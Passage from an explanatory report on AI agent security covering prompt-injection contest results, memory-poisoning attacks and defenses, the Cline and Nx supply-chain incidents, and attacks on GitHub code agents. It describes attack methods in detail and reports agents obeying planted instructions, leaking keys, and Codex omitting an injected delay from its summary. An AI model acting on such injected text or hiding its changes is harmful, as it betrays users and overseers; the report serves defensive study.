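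Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or smart-home controls, at 4.82 per cent. The rate was 3.13 per cent for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.51 per cent for coding agents. Opus 4.5 was an exception, with 1.1 per cent on computer use and 0.6 per cent on tool use. The coding scenarios started from transcripts of real coding sessions, while language models had simulated parts of the others. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models resisted attacks better in the coding scenarios because these looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the tool-use figure may be too high for real products.

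A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was −0.31 and was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2.

Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the paper. Its models also performed best, which is a reason for some caution, although participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers each. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells protection against these attacks.

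### Attacks that worked on other models

After the contest, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 contest models and two other models. Of these attacks, 2.5 per cent worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent worked against Qwen3 VL, an openly available model from China. Sixteen per cent worked against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, compared with 45 per cent against its predecessor.

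Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly from weak to strong. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Almost none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the newer data, treats this pattern as one of the main results in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

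Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on well-trained models exploit a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but differences between scenarios could explain part of the pattern. Attackers beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the final results, and those may be the ones where every model does badly. Forty-four attacks is also a small number to generalise from.

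One participant's template is better evidence that the models share a weakness. It presented the whole conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and with slight changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a template doesn't need to know which model a company uses.

### What a rate of 0.5 per cent amounts to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5 per cent and *n* at 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would need 139 attempts for a better than 50 per cent chance of at least one success. Against a model with a rate of 8.5 per cent, the attacker would need eight.

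This calculation applies to attack attempts. Dziemian instead scales the risk by all the outside inputs an agent processes, which he says may be thousands a day, but nearly all of those are ordinary emails and web pages that nobody has tampered with.

Real attempts are not independent, and the 0.5 per cent success rate is an average over very different situations. Suppose participants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios. All the successes fell in 13 of them, so the success rate in those 13 would be about 1.4 per cent, and 200 attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The observed rate in the other 24 was zero. An attacker who picked a scenario at random and made all 200 attempts there would have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one success, roughly half of what the simple formula gives. For a fixed average rate, variation between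 scenarios always lowers this chance.

Gray Swan's tests show the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100, so some attack goals seem to be much harder to reach than others, however often the attacker tries.

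An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Several models in the contest began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing methods that had worked. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone reusing a working attack therefore has a chance of success closer to one in two than one in 200. An attacker can also practise on a private account with the same model and send the victim only the version that worked.

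### Real attackers, real users and newer models

Contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off any filters outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That holds only if real attackers are no more capable than the contestants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity.

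Automated attackers may already be better than human ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks on versions of Gemini, without their external filters, and on several openly available models. The agents shared notes on what worked. They beat even models that had looked robust, and did better when the researchers gave them a more capable model. Their task was easier than the contest's, however, because the target was usually a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's vital signs during a tutoring booking, and they didn't have to hide anything from a user.

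No people played the user in Gray Swan's contest. A real customer might never read the agent's reply, or might read it, believe it and then find the wrong review on the site an hour later. The contest therefore could not measure how long an attack would go unnoticed, which often determines how much damage it does.

The models in the contest date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has since started a bug bounty for agents as companies deploy them. Newer Claude models do better on Gray Swan's test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. The trend is less clear elsewhere. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark with its own attacks and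 judges, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6 per cent and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent.

Even if every attack in a contest failed, the agents might still be vulnerable. After 6,000 attempts failed in an open challenge, Willison (2026) still advised against using agents wherever an injection could do irreversible damage. If those attempts had been independent, they would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But that limit covers only the methods the challengers tried, and Willison was concerned about an attacker with a better one.

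## False memories that take effect in later sessions

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save something false, and the agent acts on it days or weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. The account number that the joinery firm's assistant saved is an example. Gray Swan's single-turn contest did not include this kind of attack.

### How agents write and retrieve memories

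*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's memory as a store *S*, a function *W* that turns text in the context window into entries, and a function *R* that selects entries for a new request. A false memory does harm only if *W* saves it and *R* later retrieves it. The paper describes four events that lead an agent to write to memory.

| What starts the write | What the agent stores | How an attacker can use it |
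|---|---|---|
| Text that tells the agent to remember something | Whatever the text dictates | Put such a command in a page or email |
| A standing instruction to save useful information | Whatever the model judges useful | State a plausible falsehood, with no command |
| A conversation that ends or grows too long | The model's summary | Repeat a claim so that the summary keeps it |
| A completed task | The steps, as a reusable procedure | Slip an extra step into the task |

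Saved procedures carry the most risk because the agent follows them instead of just consulting them. Some agents also revise a procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so a malicious step becomes more established each time it runs.

Agents load memories in two main ways. Some search the store and load only the entries that resemble the current request, so a false entry has no effect until the user raises its subject. Others load their memory at the start of every session, so a false entry is in the context window whatever the user asks. Brodt and colleagues treat these as two kinds of persistence. The Gemini calendar invitation depended on retrieval. At least one worm rewrites an agent's configuration files, which load every session.

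Dash and colleagues tested one agent of each type, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Hermes copies its memory into its standing instructions when a session begins, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes saved 66.7 per cent of the false entries and OpenClaw saved 34.3 per cent. Once saved, a false entry affected a follow-up session 64.7 per cent of the time on Hermes and 17.4 per cent on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 43 per cent of attempts on Hermes changed a later session, compared with about 5 per cent on OpenClaw.

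The follow-up question was always on the same subject as the false entry, so OpenClaw's search had a good chance of finding it. The gap could be wider in everyday use, where most questions are about something else. But these are only two agents, and they differ in more than how they load memories.

### MINJA: poisoning by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that many people share, such as a hospital's records assistant. The agent saves past questions along with its own reasoning, and when a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar ones as examples.

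Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again, shortening the claim each round. The agent needs less prompting each time because it can use its earlier answers as examples. By the last round, the attacker asks about A without the claim, and the agent still answers with B's data and saves that exchange too.

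When a doctor later asks about A, the agent finds these records, copies their reasoning and reports on the wrong patient. The final records are hard to spot because the question in them is harmless and the agent itself wrote the false part.

Dong and colleagues tested this attack on three kinds of agent. They measured injection success, the share of the attacker's own queries for which the agent produced the false reasoning, and attack success, the share of victims' later questions that the agent answered with that reasoning.

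| Task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patient swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, medication swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping, product swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, product swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
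| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

The attack success rate is the one that matters to patients. It is lower because the attacker can word the planting queries to suit each other but cannot control what victims ask.

The attack also assumes that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues consider such a takeover realistic, but needing one makes the attack much less attractive, because its appeal is that it requires no special access.

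### What happens when the memory already holds true records

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026), argues that MINJA's success rates came from idealised conditions. It reports results for a version of the attack on a health-records agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the memory was empty, and about 7 per cent when it already held six ordinary records, two of them about the same patient. With Llama 3.1, a small open model, the rate fell from 53 per cent to zero.

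The agent retrieved only three records per question, which limited the chance that a false one would be among them. When the researchers increased this to ten, attack success rose again, to 38 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent for Llama.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison. Their experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It used one pair of patients and two to four attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries for the same kind of task. Their agent also matched questions by counting the letters that differed, while Dong and colleagues' agents matched them by meaning.

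MINJA also worked when the agent's memory contained ordinary records. Dong and colleagues mixed their attack queries with ordinary ones and varied the number of ordinary ones from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 69 to 31 per cent for swapped patients, but stayed above 80 per cent for swapped medications and products. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is whether the ordinary records concerned the victim. The ordinary queries in MINJA's main tests never mentioned the victim, whereas two of the six records in the January study did. If the protection comes from true records about the same patient, a large archive will do little for a newly admitted patient.

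### Poison that arrives by email or web page

An outsider who can't query the agent can still plant a false memory by emailing its owner. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack on personal assistants that read incoming mail and save information from it. In the paper's main example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

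The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the wording has to suit many possible requests. Torres and colleagues score a text *p* by its average similarity to a set *T* of likely requests, (1/|*T*|) Σ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*)), where *E* converts text to a vector and *q* is each request in *T*. Text with a higher score is more likely to be retrieved. They suggest drawing the requests from a public collection of office email, such as Enron's. EchoLeak addressed the same problem more crudely, with a long email split into pieces on everyday subjects.

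Across five agents, about 98 per cent of GhostWriter's payloads got into memory and about 60 per cent later took effect. So many got in because many memory systems keep nearly everything. Systems that select and rewrite what they store let in fewer. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that used GPT-5.6-Luna, found that Mem0, which has a model extract facts from each session, stored only 61 per cent of the poison. Optimising the attack text for the memory system raised this to 77 per cent. *MemPoison* (2026) gets past the rewriting in another way, by disguising the important words as a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged.

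In September 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. His attack, SpAIware, made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to his server by putting them in image addresses. OpenAI stopped the leak, but that fix alone did not prevent web pages from writing to memory. In January 2026, the security firm Radware described ZombieAgent, an attack that planted a memory instructing ChatGPT to check for an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The attacker could then change the instructions without altering the memory again.

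Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, attacked the summaries that agents on Amazon's Bedrock service write at the end of a session. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, text from a compromised web page reached the agent's long-term memory. Later sessions loaded it into the agent's planning instructions, and the agent sent the conversation history to the attacker without telling the user. Because the agent saves and loads these memories automatically, the attack works even if the user never asks about anything related to the page.

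When users share an agent's memory, a false memory planted by one can also affect another. Princeton University's AI blog describes an attack on ElizaOS, an agent that can transfer funds. The attacker planted a fake system message, and when a different user made a normal request, the agent sent the money to the attacker's wallet. The agent used the same memory on Discord, Twitter and other platforms, so a message planted on one could affect a payment requested on another.

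In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration that is weaker than its press coverage suggests. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a travel page with hidden text naming a fake firm as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, an assistant that saved the text recommends the firm to a user whose flight has been cancelled. The accompanying program contains no language model. It identifies the hidden sentences by matching fixed phrases and retrieves them by keyword, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence that a real assistant would save the text.

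### Attacks that no single step gives away

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. The colleague describes the results in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The attacks fall into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Of these, backdoor triggering and slow drift could get past tests that looked at one step at a time.

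A backdoor memory has no effect until a particular kind of request comes up. The article's example is a note in an employee's notebook saying that requests from a certain person are already approved. Anyone who inspects the employee's work before such a request arrives will find nothing wrong.

Slow drift happens through small changes, none of which stands out on its own. An attacker who wants an agent to raise its limit for automatic payments could get it to accept ten successive increases of 10 per cent, which would turn a limit of €500 into nearly €1,300. A check that compares each new limit with the previous one would pass all ten changes, but a check against the original limit would catch the attack early.

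Some of the simulated agents looked more suspicious partway through, then less suspicious before the attack worked. A tester who saw the warning signs fade might have stopped investigating. The researchers therefore recommend judging an agent over a whole sequence of interactions. *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of office assistants with eight different memory designs, supports this, finding that the same agent's safety changed substantially as its memory filled up.

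The researchers constructed all 2,614 attack sequences. The sequences can show which attacks a test misses, but not how many agents in use hold false memories or which of the four families real attackers prefer.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of real-world use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

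Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security vendor and businesses in health, finance and legal services. The practice seems to have spread largely through ready-made tools, including a free software package for adding the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

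The text arrives as the user's own message after a click, so strictly speaking this is not indirect prompt injection. A filter that examines only web pages and emails would not detect it. The user could read the full prompt in the link before clicking, but few people will expect a summary button to contain anything besides a request for a summary.

Microsoft counted attempts, but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says that results varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours that others had reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The search covered only links in email, not buttons on websites, so the number of companies doing this may be much higher than 31.

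Nine months later, in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia said that the people demonstrating memory poisoning were still mainly researchers and that attackers were not yet using it widely. This is compatible with Microsoft's report, since every company in it was a legitimate business looking for customers. But it is one expert's judgement, and Kasabji points out that a poisoned memory may leave no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find, so criminals could be using the technique somewhat more than anyone has noticed.

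### Checks on what an agent remembers

Ordinary injection filters catch only some memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained an explicit command or trigger but only 43 per cent of those that looked like plain facts or normal work. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks helped little. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, and checks on the memory itself.

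The simplest such check is to record where each entry came from, so that the agent can give less weight to a fact from an unknown web page than to one from its user. Kasabji also suggests letting unverified memories expire. But recording the origin only helps when a false entry comes from a suspect source. The joinery firm's false account number came from its real supplier's mailbox, and MINJA's false records came from the agent's own reasoning. Summaries are also hard to check this way, because they merge text from several sources into one entry.

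Faizan proposes a risk score that combines origin with four other signals. An entry gets 30 points for wording meant to shape future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar contact or web domain, 40 for contradicting an existing memory and 20 for touching a sensitive subject such as payments. The joinery firm's new account number would score at least 60, because it concerns banking and conflicts with the number on file. The contradiction test accounts for 40 of those points and would hold the entry until the user confirmed it. A false entry for a new supplier would have no earlier number to contradict. It would still score at least 50, because the supplier is unfamiliar and the subject is banking, but the supplier's genuine details would too. Faizan's simulation includes neither the contradiction test nor the check on the source's reputation, so it doesn't show how well they work.

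Scores that rely on a model's judgement have done badly in at least one test. Sunil and colleagues had a model help rate each candidate memory from 0 to 1 before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned. The system did badly even though its ratings drew on the correct answers from the test data, which a working hospital would not have.

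Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they asked GPT-4o to identify MINJA's queries. A prompt describing the patient-swapping trick caught 131 of 135 on the health-records agent but none of 135 on the shopping agent. A general request to flag anything risky caught 123 on the health-records agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Results were more encouraging in *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark separate from the rewriting attack of the same name. Without defences, poisoned memories changed between 55 and 67 per cent of answers, depending on the agent, and cleaning the memory reduced this to 27 per cent overall.

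An agent can check a memory again when it retrieves it. The GhostWriter paper combines a stricter saving policy with a screen that reads each retrieved memory and removes any that contain hidden instructions. It reports a sharp drop in successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. However, a false address contains no instruction, so the screen would have to recognise it in some other way. Scoring memories one at a time can also miss an attack, cited in *DriftGuard* (2026), that splits malicious content among several entries, each harmless by itself. *DriftGuard* instead estimates how much each retrieved memory changed what the agent did.

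*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) looks at the order of the agent's actions instead of the text. In the agents Leong studied, a successful attack had to look up a stored fact before sending an email, and monitoring software can watch for that sequence. This works only if the lookup is a visible tool call, and an agent like Hermes makes no such call because it loads its memory at the start of each session.

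*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on the memory of defences that learn. The target is a system that writes a new rule whenever an attack gets through. The attacker carries out a real attack that causes the system to write a faulty rule. That rule can still block the original attack, but it also blocks legitimate work from then on.

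## From a GitHub issue to developers' computers: the Cline release of February 2026

A false memory keeps an attack going inside an agent, but a stolen access token can keep one going even after the owner has removed the agent. This happened to Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant whose developers had set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who downloaded it.

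The researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness in December and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's account, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the security advisory on GitHub, lists the exact times.

### From the issue to the release

GitHub is a website where developers keep their code, and anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, for the projects it hosts. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that had Claude respond first to every new issue, to save its maintainers time. Claude could run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer.

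The workflow copied the issue's title, which was expected to describe a bug, into Claude's prompt next to Cline's instructions. Khan's test titles instead claimed that a tool had failed and that Claude needed to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address named Cline's repository but led to code in someone else's copy of it. Installing a package can run a script, so Claude started the attacker's program without a chance to read it.

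In Khan's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the program every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The same model resisted nearly every attempt in Gray Swan's contest. The placement of the text probably explains much of the difference. Contestants put their text in tool results, whereas the issue title was part of the prompt, where a model's instructions normally appear. Installing a package is also routine for a coding agent, and this attack didn't have to hide anything from a user.

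Claude's workflow could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no publishing credentials. The only secret it could access directly was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. But it shared a build cache with more powerful workflows. Building software involves downloading the same components repeatedly, so GitHub lets workflows store copies under agreed names and reuse them. All workflows on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if they were never set up to use it.

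A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit. An attacker can therefore push out the genuine components and store altered ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted these entries only once a day, which made this attack much harder.

Each night, another workflow built and published a test version of Cline. It took components from the cache because their names matched. It also held Cline's publishing tokens, which are secret strings that a software registry accepts in place of a login, so anyone who has one can release a new version. Altered components running inside this workflow could copy the tokens and send them to the attacker.

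The workflow for official releases did not use the cache, but this gave no protection because the nightly tokens could also publish official releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and official versions of its command-line tool.

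npm accepted the token as proof that Cline had sent the release. Users' computers then ran the release's installation script because it came under Cline's name. Only the first step in the chain depended on persuading a model. At every later step, ordinary software accepted a file or a token without checking who had supplied it.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan demonstrated only the first step, on his own copy of the repository and with his own Anthropic key. He worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and had used the same cache technique in earlier disclosures. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him saying that he did not overtly test Cline's repository, and that someone else found his test and used it against the company.

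The best evidence about that person comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used an AI forensic tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L where GitHub has an i, had opened it on 28 January with a title copied from Khan's tests. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public until recently.

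| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI workflow | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately | Khan |
| 28 January | The attacker opens the issue | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow | Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous email claims that stolen tokens still work | Khan |
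| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced every token | Khan |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | The unauthorised version appears | OSV |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks it as withdrawn | OSV |

The attacker probably got the idea from Khan's public test repository. It did not come from his blog post, which appeared 12 days after the issue. The method was also partly known already, because Aikido Security had described the same kind of misconfigured workflow in its PromptPwnd research.

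The middle of the chain is less certain. Khan writes that whoever tampered with the cache may have got in some other way, although the issue workflow is the obvious route. None of these accounts includes a record of the theft. Bargury's report states with high confidence that one person stole the tokens and published the release, but his working notes, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether a third party had obtained the tokens. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

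Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had just attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the Cline release did little damage. This is plausible, but a researcher acting in good faith is unlikely to install software on strangers' computers just to prove that a token works.

### Eight hours on npm

The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that earlier versions had come from Cline's build system with a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a package was built. This one came from a user account and had no attestation. npm allows packages without attestations, and the release stayed up for about eight hours.

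StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of all versions over the preceding 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so StepSecurity's count is roughly in line with normal traffic. Automated build systems also download packages, so the count does not show how many people downloaded the release. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

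The release changed only the version number and added one line, which installed OpenClaw. The Cline program itself was unchanged. OpenClaw, one of the two agents in Dash and colleagues' memory tests, is a legitimate product, but it can control a computer's files and command line. Likhith warns that it installs a permanent background service through which an attacker could run commands. Plate, of the security firm Endor Labs, says this release neither installed nor started that service, and he compares the attack to a prank. Plate's account fits the added line better, because that line only installed the package. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions from before the end of January, but the added line installed the latest version, which should already have contained the fix.

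The advisory rates the severity as low, based on what the release did. Bargury considers what the attacker could have done and objects that "this is as high as it gets". The same token would have allowed a release that stole every password on those computers. If the attacker obtained the other tokens around the start of February, as the failed nightly builds suggest, they also had about a week to send an update to users of the editor extension, for which Cline claimed 5 million installations.

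### A token that outlived the agent

Khan reported the weakness through GitHub's private channel and by email on 1 January. He then contacted a developer and the chief executive, and wrote to the security address again, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The attacker had opened the issue 27 days after Khan's first report, so a prompt response would probably have prevented the theft.

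Cline then replaced its tokens for both extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong npm token. It believed the exposed token was gone because an npm management page showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Khan forwarded the anonymous email the next day. Cline replied that it had revoked all earlier tokens, that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything. Six days later, the attacker used the token Cline believed it had deleted to publish an unauthorised release on npm.

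Removing the AI agent had closed the way in, but the attacker no longer needed that route, because anyone with a valid token can publish from any computer without using the model that exposed the token.

Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues and says any future automation will have read-only access and no shell. Workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and staff now test whether an old credential still works instead of trusting a management page. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a short-lived credential from a particular workflow, so there is no lasting token to steal. Plate found that Cline had already set this up before the attack but had left the older token method enabled.

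### Nx: from the package to the agent

Six months earlier, attackers had stolen an npm token from Nx, a widely used tool for building software, in an incident known as s1ngularity. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that an Nx workflow checked the titles of proposed code changes and pasted each one into a shell command. The attackers put commands in a title, and the shell ran them with permission to change the repository. They used that access to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which copied the token.

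No AI model was involved up to this point, but the attack began much like the one on Cline. In both, text that anyone could write reached a program that could run commands. A programmer can fix the Nx flaw by passing the title to the shell as plain data. Cline had no such fix for a language model, so it had to take away the agent's tools or remove the agent.

The attackers used AI later, on the victims' computers. On 26 August 2025 they published versions of Nx that searched each computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then uploaded what they found to public GitHub pages. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q and prompted them to search for secrets. Many developers already had these tools installed. The request came from a program on the user's own computer, so the agents had little reason to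 suspect that it came from someone else. The attack entered through the supply layer and then reached the agents, whereas at Cline an agent gave the attacker a way into the supply layer.

Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. It is unclear how much the tools contributed. Okta attributes most of the work to them, while Strumpflohner says only that the malware attempted to use them. BeyondMachines cites a count by the security firm Wiz of more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, which doesn't separate what the AI tools found from what the rest of the malware found.

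The Nx packages were online for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi, and did far more damage than the Cline release did in eight. In both cases, the missing provenance attestation was an early sign of trouble. StepSecurity, which sells a tool that enforces a delay, recommends waiting two days before adopting a new version. Waiting that long would have avoided both releases, with or without the tool.

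A malicious package can also change what an agent does to other people's code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a package rewrote the file that gives OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, its instructions for a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little risk, because anyone who controls a package can already run code. That is true of the computer where the package runs, but the delay is in the project's source code and would remain there after someone removed the package. A malicious skill could plant instructions in much the same way, and worms can spread through skills.

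### Later attacks on build systems

The Cline pattern recurred in 2026, though mainly in researchers' demonstrations. In April, Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University made three AI agents on GitHub reveal credentials with an attack they called "Comment and Control". According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Anthropic's code reviewer followed instructions in the title of a proposed change and posted its keys in a comment, labeled as a security finding. Google's agent also published its key in a comment.

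GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected, but Guan got past all three of its safeguards. GitHub had removed secrets from the process in which the agent ran commands, but the agent could still read them from its parent process. Encoding the secrets differently hid them from a scanner. The agent then sent them out in an ordinary code upload, which the firewall allowed. The attack required a person to assign the planted issue to Copilot first. Anthropic rated the flaw in its own product 9.4 out of 10, while GitHub initially called Copilot's flaw a known design limitation.

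The closest parallel to the Cline attack appeared in November. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) started with a prompt injection against the workflow that labels issues for Codex. They then escaped the agent's sandbox, read secrets from memory and used cache poisoning to work towards the Codex package on npm. The sandbox made this attack harder than the one on Cline, where Claude could run commands without escaping a sandbox, but both attacks ended up at the shared cache.

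Real attackers were active too, but their largest reported campaign did not target AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports Radware's finding that someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes to 61 projects, most within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts contained hidden shell commands, which work only where a workflow pastes the text into shell code, as at Nx. Radware found signs that the commands ran in two cases, but could not tell whether they had altered any code. Cline's is the only case described here in which an attack on an AI agent apparently led to an unauthorised release that people installed.

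GitHub, which also runs npm, has tried to make such attacks harder by changing both services, as Ose and Steindler (2026) described in July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Trusted publishing, the remedy that Nx and Cline both chose, has since had a flaw of its own. Adebayo (2026) reported in October, in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, that the affected packages had 10 million downloads between them.

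Even without that flaw, trusted publishing does not protect against altered components that run inside the release workflow. The registry would accept whatever the correct workflow sent, possibly with a valid attestation. Cline's ban on caches in those workflows blocks the route used against it. Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, which could stop an attacker who got in another way, but only if that person notices a problem with the release.

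## One web page that takes over a team of agents

At Cline, the same agent read the misleading issue title and ran the attacker's program. Many systems now assign web browsing and code execution to separate agents, so the agent that reads a web page cannot run code. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a false error message can get past this separation.

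### How a false error becomes an order

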